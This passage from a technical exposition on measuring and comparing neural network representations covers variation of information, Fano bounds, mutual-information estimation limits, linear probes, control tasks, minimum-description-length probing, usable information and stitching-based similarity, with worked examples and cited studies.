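Knowing M₂ leaves M₁ uncertain only when the input is in {5,6,7}, which happens 3/8 of the time. Two of these three inputs belong to M₁'s group {5,6} and one belongs to {7,8}, so the uncertainty is 0.92 bits and H(M₁|M₂) = 3/8 × 0.92 ≈ 0.34 bits. Knowing M₁ leaves M₂ uncertain only when the input is in {7,8}, which happens 1/4 of the time. The uncertainty is then 1 bit, so H(M₂|M₁) = 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 bits.

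### Variation of information

The sum of the two shortfalls is the variation of information:

VI(M₁,M₂) = H(M₁|M₂) + H(M₂|M₁).

The variation of information is about 0.59 bits in the example. In *Comparing the information content of probabilistic representation spaces* (2024), Murphy, Dillavou and Bassett credit Meilă with coining the name in 2003 for comparisons between clusterings. They add that Shannon in 1953 and Crutchfield in 1990 had already recognised the quantity as a distance between information sources.

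Variation of information is a metric, provided that losslessly equivalent representations count as the same point. It is symmetric, it is zero only under lossless equivalence, and it satisfies the triangle inequality. The last property follows from

H(M₁|M₃) ≤ H(M₁,M₂|M₃) = H(M₂|M₃) + H(M₁|M₂,M₃) ≤ H(M₂|M₃) + H(M₁|M₂),

together with the same argument in the other direction. If one network is within 0.1 bits of a reference network and another is within 0.2, the two are within 0.3 bits of each other. A researcher with 50 networks can therefore bound all 1,225 pairwise distances by comparing each network with a single reference.

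A distance of half a bit matters more when the representations carry 2 bits than when they carry 100, so some researchers prefer a normalised score. Strehl and Ghosh proposed dividing the mutual information by the geometric mean of the two entropies, which gives 0.85 in the example. Dividing by the joint entropy instead gives 0.74. Both scores reach 1 only when the representations are losslessly equivalent.

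Any symmetric score leaves out the direction of the information loss. In the earlier examples with two bits a and b, the single unit ReLU(a+b−1) is a function of the pair (a, b), but it lacks 1.19 bits of the pair's information. The sum and the difference of a and b each lack half a bit of the other's information. The normalised mutual information is similar in the two cases, 0.64 and 0.67, although one representation determines the other only in the first. Reporting the loss in each direction separately distinguishes the two cases.

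### From bits to errors

A shortfall in bits constrains how often a reader of M₂ can guess M₁ correctly. Let e be the probability that the best possible guess is wrong, let K be the number of values that M₁ can take, and let h(e) be the entropy of a yes-or-no variable that is true with probability e. Fano's inequality states that

H(M₁|M₂) ≤ h(e) + e·log₂(K−1).

To see why, suppose we send M₁ to someone who already knows M₂. We first tell the receiver whether their best guess is right, which takes at most h(e) bits on average. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability e, we must also tell them which of the K−1 remaining values is correct.

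A second bound limits the error from above:

e ≤ H(M₁|M₂)/2.

For the proof, fix a value of M₂ and let p be the probability of the most likely value of M₁. The best guess of M₁ is then wrong with probability 1−p.

1. If p is at least ½, merge all the other values into one. Merging can't increase entropy, so the original entropy is at least h(p). The curve h is concave and falls from 1 at p = ½ to 0 at p = 1, so it never drops below the straight line 2(1−p).
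2. If p is less than ½, no value has a probability above p, so the entropy is at least log₂(1/p), which is greater than 2(1−p).

In both cases the error is at most half the entropy, and averaging over the values of M₂ gives the bound.

In the example with eight inputs, a reader of M₂ who sees the group {5,6,7} should guess {5,6} and will be wrong on input 7. A reader of M₁ who sees {7,8} can only pick one of the two. Each best guess therefore errs 1/8 of the time, which lies within the limits that the two inequalities set:

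| Guess | Shortfall | Least error under Fano's inequality | Actual error | Half the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ from M₂ | 0.34 bits | 4.6% | 12.5% | 17.2% |
| M₂ from M₁ | 0.25 bits | 3.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

If M₁ has many values, the shortfall can be large even when guesses of M₁ from M₂ are rarely wrong. Suppose that M₂ determines M₁ 99% of the time, and that in the remaining 1% it leaves 2¹⁰⁰⁰ values equally likely. The shortfall is then about 10 bits.

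### Rare distinctions

A small shortfall, on the other hand, can hide a distinction that matters. A yes-or-no property that is true of one input in a thousand has an entropy of

0.001·log₂(1000) + 0.999·log₂(1/0.999) ≈ 0.011 bits.

Suppose M₂ carries 10 bits, and M₁ carries the same 10 bits plus an independent property that holds for 0.1% of inputs, such as whether a message describes a medical emergency. The normalised mutual information between M₁ and M₂ is 0.9994. Someone who sees only M₂ and always guesses "no emergency" is right 99.9% of the time but misses every emergency.

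The bound on errors shows how small the shortfall must be to rule this out. Any property that M₁ determines has conditional entropy given M₂ no greater than the shortfall, H(M₁|M₂), so a reader of M₂ can detect it with an overall error rate of at most half the shortfall. For a property with a frequency of 0.001, guaranteeing that the reader misses at most a tenth of its cases requires an error rate of at most 0.0001, and therefore a shortfall of at most 0.0002 bits.

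The variation of information therefore depends on how often each input occurs, unlike exact equivalence, which depends only on which inputs can occur. With the same two groupings of eight inputs, the variation of information falls from 0.59 to 0.006 bits if inputs 7 and 8 each occur one time in 2,000 and the other six are equally likely. Yet M₁ still doesn't distinguish 7 from 8, and M₂ still doesn't distinguish 7 from 5. A researcher who cares about rare inputs can give them more weight in the comparison, but must know in advance which inputs those are.

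### Equal information about other variables

Researchers often compare representations by how much information each carries about some label. Two representations can carry equal amounts without being equivalent, as in the earlier example of the sum and difference of a and b. But those two carry different amounts of information about other variables. For example, the sum carries 1.5 bits about itself, while the difference carries only 1 bit about the sum.

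In *Parametric inference in the large data limit using maximally informative models*, Kinney and Atwal (2012) study experiments in which a system computes a representation of a signal and an observer sees a noisy measurement of that representation. They call two candidate representations information equivalent if both have the same mutual information with the measurement in every possible experiment of this kind. They prove that this holds exactly when an invertible map relates the two representations.

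If an invertible map relates M₁ and M₂, they carry the same amount of information about every measurement, because invertible maps preserve mutual information. For the converse, suppose they carry the same amount of information about every measurement, including a noiseless measurement of M₁ itself. M₁ carries all the information about this measurement, so M₂ must too, which makes M₁ a function of M₂. Swapping M₁ and M₂ gives the reverse map. The same conclusion holds if we also compare other measures that obey the data processing inequality, such as Rényi's generalisation of mutual information.

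Mutual information can't identify the code a system uses to store a quantity. An experiment on gene regulation illustrates this. Kinney and colleagues measured gene expression for about 50,000 mutant versions of a stretch of bacterial DNA. They modelled the energy with which a protein binds to the DNA as a linear function of the sequence, and chose the parameters that gave the most information about the measurements. This left the scale of the energy and an additive constant undetermined, because changing either is an invertible map, which leaves mutual information unchanged. There were two binding proteins, so four quantities were undetermined in total.

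Combining the two energies in a nonlinear formula for the transcription rate left only one quantity undetermined in a model with 204 parameters. ReLU layers restrict changes of code for a similar reason. An invertible change to one part of a system preserves the information in the output only if it survives the next nonlinear step.

### Agents with small but nonzero regret

Nayebi proves that two minimal agents have equivalent memories only in the limit of vanishing regret, and gives no version of Corollary 5 in bits. At finite regret δ, Theorem 5 still limits A, the probability of drawing a merged pair with a test that separates it:

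A ≤ 2δ/c(γ).

With finitely many histories, approximate conditions can guarantee exact equivalence. In the earlier example with four histories and three decision profiles, merging any two histories with different profiles causes a regret of at least 0.012. Any agent whose memory is γ-minimal and whose regret is below 0.012 must keep exactly the three required states, so any two such agents have losslessly equivalent memories.

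This threshold shrinks as the number of histories grows, because each pair becomes less likely. Fano's inequality then gives a bound in bits if three conditions hold. The evaluation must draw the two histories in a pair independently from the same distribution, every pair with different profiles must have separating tests with a total probability of at least η, and every state of M₂ must have a probability of at least r.

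1. The probability that M₂ merges a pair with different profiles is at most 2δ/(c(γ)η).
2. Consider a state of M₂ with probability q, and let g be the probability that two histories drawn from it have different profiles. This state contributes q²g to the probability in step 1. The best guess of the profile from this state errs with probability at most g, so the state contributes at most qg to the overall error. Since q is at least r, the overall error is at most e = 2δ/(c(γ)ηr).
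3. If M₁ is γ-minimal, the profile determines it, so the best guess of M₁ from M₂ has an error of at most e as well. Fano's inequality turns this into a bound on H(M₁|M₂), as long as e is at most (K−1)/K.

With γ = 0.2, η = 0.1, r = 0.01 and 100 states in M₁, the shortfall is at most 0.06 bits if the regret is one in a million. If the regret is one in a thousand, the bound on the error exceeds 1, so there is no guarantee on the shortfall.

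The guarantee is also weaker for rarely used tests. Nayebi shows that when an evaluation is made up of separate blocks of tests, the bound on A within a block is 2δ/(p·c(γ)), where p is the block's share of the total. An agent could therefore ignore the distinctions needed for one test in a thousand and still have low average regret.

### Infinite and saturated information

All of this assumes discrete representations. In noiseless networks with continuous inputs, the mutual information between input and activations can be infinite, and the shortfall is undefined when it is the difference between two infinite quantities. *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2020) shows that the mutual information is infinite for almost all weights in common types of these networks. With discrete inputs, it is finite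 but piecewise constant in the weights, so its gradient is zero wherever it is defined and can't be used for training.

On a finite sample, mutual information is finite but often uninformative. If a network gives different activations to each of N equally weighted inputs, its representation carries exactly log₂N bits. For 100,000 distinct prompts, this is 16.6 bits for every injective language model, trained or untrained. The variation of information between any two of these models is therefore zero on the sample, which is the lookup-table equivalence described earlier.

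Grouping similar activations into bins avoids this saturation, but the result then depends on the bins. For example, if one network has an activation x that is uniform between 0 and 1, and another has x², each activation determines the other. With two equal-width bins for each, x enters its upper bin at x = 0.5 and x² enters its upper bin at x = 0.71, so inputs in between have different bin numbers in the two networks. The binned variables share only 0.38 bits, and their variation of information is 1.11 bits. With eight bins, the variation of information is 1.36 bits, so finer bins don't necessarily help. If the bins are so fine that each sampled input has its own, the variation of information drops to zero, but this would happen for any other pair of injective layers too.

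Using a tolerance instead of fixed bins causes another problem. With a tolerance of 1, the activations 0 and 0.8 count as equal, and so do 0.8 and 1.6, but 0 and 1.6 don't. Equality within a tolerance therefore doesn't define a partition of the activations, so entropy has no clear meaning for it.

These choices affected a dispute about how networks learn. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had reported that training first increases the information a layer carries about the input and then compresses it. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues found in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) that the compression depended on the activation function. It generally did not appear with ReLU, but it did with tanh, which flattens at both ends and so pushes many activations into the outermost bins. They also found networks that generalised well without compressing.

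*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) explained that the binned estimates had been tracking clustering. In a deterministic network with an invertible activation function such as tanh, the true mutual information with the input is typically constant or infinite, so it can't show compression. The binned estimate falls when a layer maps inputs of the same class close together, which changes the layer's geometry but need not destroy any information.

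Adding noise to the activations makes mutual information finite, but no longer invariant under invertible maps such as rescaling. If an activation has a normal distribution with variance 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noisy activation carries ½·log₂(101), or 3.3 bits, about the original. Multiplying the activation by 10 without changing the noise raises this to 6.6 bits, even though the next layer could divide its weights by 10 to keep the network's function the same.

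### How much a sample can certify

Even for discrete representations, estimates of mutual information from a sample can be badly wrong. Suppose M₁ and M₂ each take 1,000 equally likely values and are independent, so their mutual information is zero. In a sample of 1,000 inputs, almost no pair of values occurs more than once, so the values of M₁ appear to predict those of M₂. Treating the sample frequencies as the true probabilities gives an estimate of about 8.3 bits.

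McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit on any method that gives a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information, whatever the underlying distribution. The bound it computes from N samples can't exceed a constant times log N.

Suppose that M₁ and M₂ are identical and uniform over so many values that a sample of N inputs contains no repeats. If there were only N² values, the sample would still have no repeats about 61% of the time, and the mutual information would be log₂(N²) = 2·log₂N bits. A method that reported more than this whenever it saw no repeats would therefore often be wrong for the smaller distribution. With 100,000 samples, 2·log₂N is about 33 bits, and the prompts given to a language model can easily have more entropy than that.

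The shortfall, H(M₁|M₂), can be easier to certify than the total mutual information. If a fixed predictor assigns probabilities to the values of M₁ from M₂, its expected log loss is an upper bound on the shortfall. Error rates also give a bound. If a predictor makes no errors on 10,000 new inputs, its true error rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. If M₁ has at most 2¹⁰⁰ values, Fano's inequality then limits the shortfall to about 0.034 bits. The sample is therefore large enough to certify that very little information is missing, even though it is too small to certify 100 bits of mutual information. The missing information could still include the rare distinctions described above.

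The shortfall may be zero even if the predictor does poorly, because a better predictor may exist. For example, an encrypted copy of M₁ has no shortfall, but a predictor without the key would recover almost nothing from it.

### Representations with noise of their own

Some networks already have noise in their activations, so researchers don't need to choose a noise level. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder assigns each input a probability distribution, usually normal, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. Two inputs with overlapping distributions are only partly distinguishable. Murphy and colleagues adapt normalised mutual information and variation of information to such representations.

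The standard formulas fail here because part of a representation's entropy is noise that carries no information about the input. For example, if a is a fair bit and U is a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time, then a second draw U′ from the same encoder, independent of U given a, disagrees with U 18% of the time. The mutual information between U and U′ is only 0.32 bits, and the standard variation of information is 1.36 bits, so the formulas make two draws of the same representation look very different.

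Murphy and colleagues therefore replace the entropy H(U) with I(U;U′), the information that two draws from the same encoder share. For two representations U and V,

VI(U,V) = I(U;U′) + I(V;V′) − 2·I(U;V),

and the normalised score is I(U;V) divided by the geometric mean of I(U;U′) and I(V;V′). Identical representations now have a distance of 0 and a score of 1, and without noise both formulas reduce to the standard ones. The price is that the new distance no longer always satisfies the triangle inequality.

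A high score also no longer means that two representations carry similar amounts of information. Let V be a copy of a that is wrong 30% of the time. U carries 0.53 bits about a and V carries only 0.12, yet their normalised score is 0.98. The adapted variation of information between them is 0.19 bits, which does reflect the difference.

The encoder's distributions are known exactly, which makes estimation easier. Given an input, U and V are independent, so

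I(U;V) = I(X;U) + I(X;V) − I(X;U,V),

and random draws from the known distributions can estimate each term on the right. A faster method takes a sample of inputs and records how much each pair's distributions overlap. The resulting table gives a lower bound on the information, and multiplying two tables entry by entry gives the table for the combined representation. The method was about 100 times faster on a small test, but it can't report more than log₂N bits from N inputs.

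In that test, Murphy and colleagues encoded 64 points in nine ways, trained a classifier on each encoding to identify the original point, and compared the classifiers' predictions. Variation of information ranked the pairs of encodings in much the same order as this comparison, without any classifier. Unlike some geometric measures, it detected similarities between encodings that separated the points in the same way but had different shapes.

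### Ensembles of autoencoders

Murphy and colleagues then compared individual units across 50 VAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. Each VAE had ten noisy units. On simple images of shapes, the result depended on β, which sets the penalty on the encoder for transmitting information. With β = 4, only a group of units encoding the shape's size recurred clearly. With β = 16, units for horizontal position, vertical position and size recurred throughout the ensemble.

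On images of cars, seven kinds of unit recurred across networks, but they didn't match the dataset's labelled properties. Three of them mixed information about the camera angle and the car. Comparing the networks only with the labels would have missed this agreement.

The information in all ten units together was largely consistent across sets of five VAEs, but the result for the car dataset is uninformative. Distinguishing all of its almost 18,000 images takes about 14 bits, and most of the networks kept every image distinct, which is enough to explain their near-perfect agreement. On photographs of toys, no network kept more than about 80% of the available information, and agreement varied with the training method and its settings. On both datasets, and on one of celebrity faces, agreement dropped during training around when the total information rose sharply, then recovered.

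In a final experiment, Murphy and colleagues used the scores as training goals. The inputs differed only in hue, which forms a circle. Each VAE had a single unit, so it had to cut the circle somewhere and gave some similar hues very different codes. The researchers optimised a new two-dimensional representation to be as similar as possible, on average, to those in the ensemble. With either the normalised score or variation of information, the new representation came closer to a full circle as the ensemble grew. When they maximised mutual information alone, the points scattered until none overlapped. A representation that separates every input has the maximum possible mutual information with any other, so this goal doesn't penalise distinctions that are absent from the ensemble.

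## Linear probes and the information a limited reader can use

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could recover from a layer, including anything that only a lookup table or a decryption key would reveal. Researchers who study trained networks usually use a much weaker reader, most often a linear probe. This is a linear classifier or regression trained on frozen activations to predict some property of the input.

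### Training and scoring a probe

To test whether a layer encodes part of speech, a researcher runs labelled text through the network and records the layer's activation vector h for each word. The network's own weights stay fixed. The probe gives the possible labels the probabilities

softmax(Ah + c),

where softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Training adjusts the matrix A and the vector c to reduce the log loss on part of the labelled data. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy or log loss on the rest.

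*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe of this kind for truth. After some preprocessing, a linear classifier on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B distinguished true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. That accuracy needs a baseline, because the wording of the text may also predict the label. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trained a probe at every layer to distinguish the two sentences in matched pairs. For one dataset of moral judgements, the probe had to beat a classifier that used only weighted word counts by at least ten percentage points.

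### Which re-encodings change the score

An invertible affine re-encoding doesn't change the probe's best possible score, because changing A and c can compensate for it. Similarly, changing the weights of a network's next layer can compensate for a linear change of code.

Even this can fail if training penalises large weights. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) uses ridge regression, which sets the weights to

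W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X holds the activations, Y holds the labels, and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose the target equals a single activation with variance 1, and the penalty is 0.01 per example. The probe then explains 99.99% of the target's variance. Dividing the activation by 100 loses no information, but recovering the target now takes a weight of 100, which the penalty discourages. The probe explains only 2% of the variance.

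Nonlinear re-encodings can change the score without any penalty. Let a and b be independent fair bits, and let e = a XOR b, which is 1 when they differ. One network stores (a, b) and another stores (a, e):

| a | b | First code (a, b) | Second code (a, e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The codes are losslessly equivalent, since b = a XOR e. A logistic probe for b on the first code can put a large weight on the second unit and bring its log loss as close to zero as desired. On the second code, no logistic probe does better than guessing:

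1. The probe computes a score t = w₁a + w₂e + c and gives b = 1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Its loss is log₂(1 + exp(−m)), where the margin m is t if b = 1 and −t if b = 0.
2. The two inputs with b = 1 have (a, e) equal to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and their scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c. The two inputs with b = 0 have (a, e) equal to (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their scores add up to the same total. The four margins therefore average zero.
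3. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so its average is at least its value at the average margin, which is log₂2 = 1 bit.

A probe that always answers "50%" also has a loss of 1 bit. But the linear threshold rule "b = 1 unless a and e are both 0" is right on three of the four inputs. A researcher who searched for the most accurate linear classifier would therefore report 75% accuracy, while one who minimised log loss would do no better than always answering "50%".

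A slightly stronger reader recovers b exactly, since b = ReLU(a + e) − 2·ReLU(a + e − 1). The second code is also not worse in general, because a linear probe can read e from it but gets no information about e from the first code.

### The same effect in a trained network

The effect appears in Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to produce legal moves in the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained linear and nonlinear probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the linear probes had error rates above 20%, while the nonlinear ones got as low as 1.7–4.6% in deeper layers.

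*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A disc's colour is the XOR of this bit and the bit that records whose turn it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) trained linear probes for colour and for ownership on eight layers. Colour accuracy stayed near 75% throughout, while ownership accuracy rose to 99.5%.

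*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found a similar gap, with linear accuracies of 74.5% and 98.6%. It also compared the probes with a baseline that uses only where players placed discs and ignores later flips. The linear probe for colour did worse than this baseline, so its 74.5% accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks colour in a linear form.

A model can also represent the XOR of two features alongside the features themselves. *Compressed Computation* (2025) discusses an observation by Marks that linear probes can often read such XORs. A probe could therefore learn the XOR instead of the intended feature when its training data lack variety. If feature v₂ is always 0 in the training data, then v₁ and v₁ XOR v₂ are identical there, but they differ wherever v₂ is 1. In the small network that the paper analyses, the weight vector needed to read the XOR is about 2.4 times as long as the one needed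 to read v₁, so a probe with a weight penalty tends to favour v₁.

### A perfect probe measures the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* for using the strongest probe available, since weaker probes can miss information. They treat probing as estimating I(T;R), the mutual information between a linguistic property T and a representation R. A probe's expected log loss is an upper bound on H(T|R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on I(T;R). A probe with lower expected loss gives a tighter bound.

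But Pimentel and colleagues also show that this makes the answer trivial. Suppose a network gives every word in every sentence a different vector. The map from sentences to vectors is then invertible, so the representation carries exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. They supported the premise by noting that there are only countably many sentences, while the space of vectors is uncountable, so two words should almost never get the same vector. Nikolaou and colleagues later proved injectivity for transformers that process text from left to right, but their theorem doesn't cover BERT, the model in the 2020 experiments, which reads text in both directions.

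A perfect probe would thus return the same number for every injective network, including an untrained one, and that number would be a fact about language. Comparing the result with a baseline doesn't avoid this. Pimentel and colleagues define the gain of a representation as

I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)),

where c(R) keeps only the identity of the word. With perfect probes, the gain is the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the word's tag, which again doesn't depend on the network.

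Their experiments show how far real probes are from perfect. In eleven languages, they compared deep networks trained as probes on multilingual BERT with probes on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. English part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The BERT probe left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the fastText probe left 0.39. In six of the languages, however, the BERT probe did no better than the fastText probe. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits and the fastText probe left 0.23.

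The true gain can't be negative, because the word is a function of its BERT vector. The negative estimates reflect how hard it was to learn the tags from each kind of vector with limited data. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study this "ease of extraction", but did not define it.

### Control tasks

An earlier proposal subtracts what a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, noted that an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless representation. So they also trained each probe on a control task, which assigns every distinct word a fixed random tag. A probe can succeed at this task on new sentences only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random tags.

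They tested this on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe identified 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units identified 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe's small advantage on the real tags could therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on the real tags.

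Two representations can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than one on the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, which helps a probe predict the tag.

Pimentel and colleagues objected that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so a good probe shouldn't be penalised for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that success on a control task comes only from the probe. A control task gives each word a fixed random tag, so activations that make the word easy to read also make its tag easy to learn. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, and a nonlinear re-encoding of the activations can change it.

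### The length of a code for the labels

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, give ease of extraction a unit. Suppose Alice has activations and labels for n examples, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. With the method they call an online code, she does this in stages:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without using the activations, which costs t₁·log₂K bits if there are K possible labels.
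2. Both train the same probe on these examples. Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block of labels, at a cost equal to the probe's log loss on that block.
3. Both retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until Bob has all the labels.

The code is short if the probe learns the task from few examples. A second method, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and adds them to the log loss. The two methods gave similar results on ELMo, where Voita and Titov used a probe with two hidden layers. The table shows the online code, in thousands of bits:

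| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. On layers 1 and 2, accuracy differences of 6 to 8 points corresponded to codes five or six times as long. Code length also stayed stable across ten probe settings, but accuracy varied.

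The expected code length can't fall below the conditional entropy of the labels given the activations. A short code therefore shows that the information is present, but a long one may only mean that the probe learned it slowly. In the XOR example, a logistic probe for b would need about one bit per label on the second code, however many labels Alice sends.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, build the reader's limits into the definition of information. They start from a predictive family V, the set of functions that the reader may use to turn a representation Z into probabilities for a label Y. Two quantities measure the reader's remaining uncertainty:

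- H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average log loss that functions in V can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, when they see Z.
- H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity when they see nothing.

The usable information is the difference,

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|Z).

In the XOR example, let V be the logistic probes. Without any input, the best loss for b is 1 bit. The first code reduces it to 0 and the second leaves it at 1, so

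I_V((a, b) → b) = 1 bit and I_V((a, e) → b) = 0 bits.

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information, and both codes carry 1 bit. If V contains linear predictions with normally distributed errors of fixed variance, usable information is proportional to R², the share of the label's variance that a linear regression explains. Xu and colleagues require that the reader can always ignore the input, so usable information is never negative.

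Re-encoding Z with an invertible map φ leaves the usable information about every label unchanged if composing any member of V with either φ or its inverse gives another member of V. This follows from the definition because applying a reader f to φ(Z) is the same as applying f∘φ to Z. Logistic probes meet the condition when φ is an invertible affine map, but not when φ maps (a, b) to (a, e).

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when a network processes its input. Translating (a, e) into (a, b) raises the usable information about b from 0 to 1 bit. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which makes its topic far easier to predict. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because the processing makes existing information more usable without adding any. Usable information can also differ by direction.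 A cryptographic one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, so a reader limited to fast algorithms can predict the output from the input but not the reverse.

Limiting the reader also makes estimation easier. McAllester and Stratos proved that no method can certify much more than log N bits of mutual information from N samples. For usable information, Xu and colleagues give an error bound that grows with the complexity of V and shrinks as the sample grows. For linear regression in which the activation vectors, targets and weights all have length at most 1, their bound implies that an estimate from 100,000 samples is within about 0.14 bits of the true value with 90% confidence, however many units the layer has.

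### Probe accuracy in current language models

Recent studies have adapted control tasks to the shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from a model's written reasoning to predict which states would produce the right answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control task therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

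A control can also overturn a result. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 nonlinear probes on six language models. The correct colour of an object was among the probes' top ten predictions 82–88% of the time. Control probes trained on shuffled answers scored 88–99%, and did at least as well on every model. Without the control, the study would have reported that the colour was decodable.

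Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use the information the probe reads. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) selected trials on which a model gave the wrong answer and trained a linear probe on its final layer. The probe picked the correct answer out of about 50 candidates 74% of the time. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the direction of a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features. The features that mattered most to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's answers. Removing the features that mattered to both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

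In other cases, the decoded information does affect the output. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) found that linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B recovered a running count and the position in the sequence with an R² of 0.9998. Patching the corresponding part of Qwen's activations changed its predictions far more than patching random parts did.

Poor probe accuracy is even harder to interpret. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) considers an auditor who uses a linear probe to check a model for gender stereotypes. The probe's performance depends on the shape of the representation, how many inputs carry any evidence of gender, and the sample size. A low score could mean that the model is unbiased or that the audit was too weak to detect the bias.

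### Equivalence for a limited reader

Probes measure one label at a time. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, use the same theory to compare two whole representations. They call representations Z₁ and Z₂ functionally similar for a label Y if neither adds information about Y to the other:

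I(Z₂;Y|Z₁) = 0 and I(Z₁;Y|Z₂) = 0.

They call them representationally similar if the same holds with the input X in place of Y. In a network without noise, X determines both representations, so for discrete inputs I(X;Z₂|Z₁) equals the Shannon shortfall H(Z₂|Z₁). The two conditions therefore amount to lossless equivalence. Similarity for a detailed label implies similarity for any coarser label computed from it, so representational similarity implies functional similarity for every label that is a function of the input.

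Almudévar and Ortega connect these definitions to stitching, which feeds one network's activations through a map into the later layers, or head, of another. If Z₁ and Z₂ are functionally similar, stitching doesn't increase the loss in either direction, provided that the heads are optimal and the maps are unrestricted. Almudévar and Ortega also state the converse, which is false. In their proof, they infer from equal losses that neither representation adds information to the other, which doesn't follow.

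As a counterexample, let the input be three independent fair bits, u, v and w, and let the label be their majority value. One network keeps only u and the other keeps only v. Each predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, and each network's head works just as well on the other's activation, so stitching is perfect in both directions. But u and v are independent, so the two representations share no information. Knowing u leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label, and also knowing v reduces this to 0.5 bits.

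The version for a limited reader replaces both conditional informations with usable ones, where

I_V(Z₂ → Y|Z₁) = H_V(Y|Z₁) − H_V(Y|Z₁,Z₂).

For stitching, the family V contains the second network's head, which reads Z₂, and the same head preceded by any permitted map, which reads Z₁. The usable conditional information is then the increase in loss caused by stitching, or zero if there is no increase. It is zero in the majority example because no function in V reads u and v together. A value of zero shows that Z₁ can replace Z₂ for this head, but not that they carry the same information.

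### Scores in both directions

Exact zeros are rare in practice, so Almudévar and Ortega define two scores. The functional score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the original network's accuracy. The representational score is the R² of the best permitted map from one layer to the other,

1 − (mean squared error)/(variance of the target layer).

Each score is the lower of the values computed in the two directions, so a representation can't score well just because it contains the other. For example, an affine map from the pair (a, b) to the single unit ReLU(a + b − 1) has an R² of 0.67, but the best map back has an R² of only 0.33, so the representational score is 0.33.

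The representational score never falls when the family of maps grows, because the best map in a larger family has an error at least as low. The two XOR codes have a score of 0 if the map must be orthogonal, 0.25 if it may also rescale all activations by a common factor, 0.5 if it may be any affine map, and 1 if it may include a small hidden layer. How similar two layers are therefore depends on which family of maps is allowed.

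Almudévar and Ortega tested the framework on 58 image classifiers with 14 architectures, trained on six datasets. They formed 314 pairs of models and compared 12,459 pairs of layers, using three families of maps: orthogonal, orthogonal with rescaling, and affine. They reported four main results:

- Stitching often worked much better in one direction than in the other.
- Every pair of layers scored highest with affine maps and lowest with orthogonal ones. The theory guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the fitting worked.
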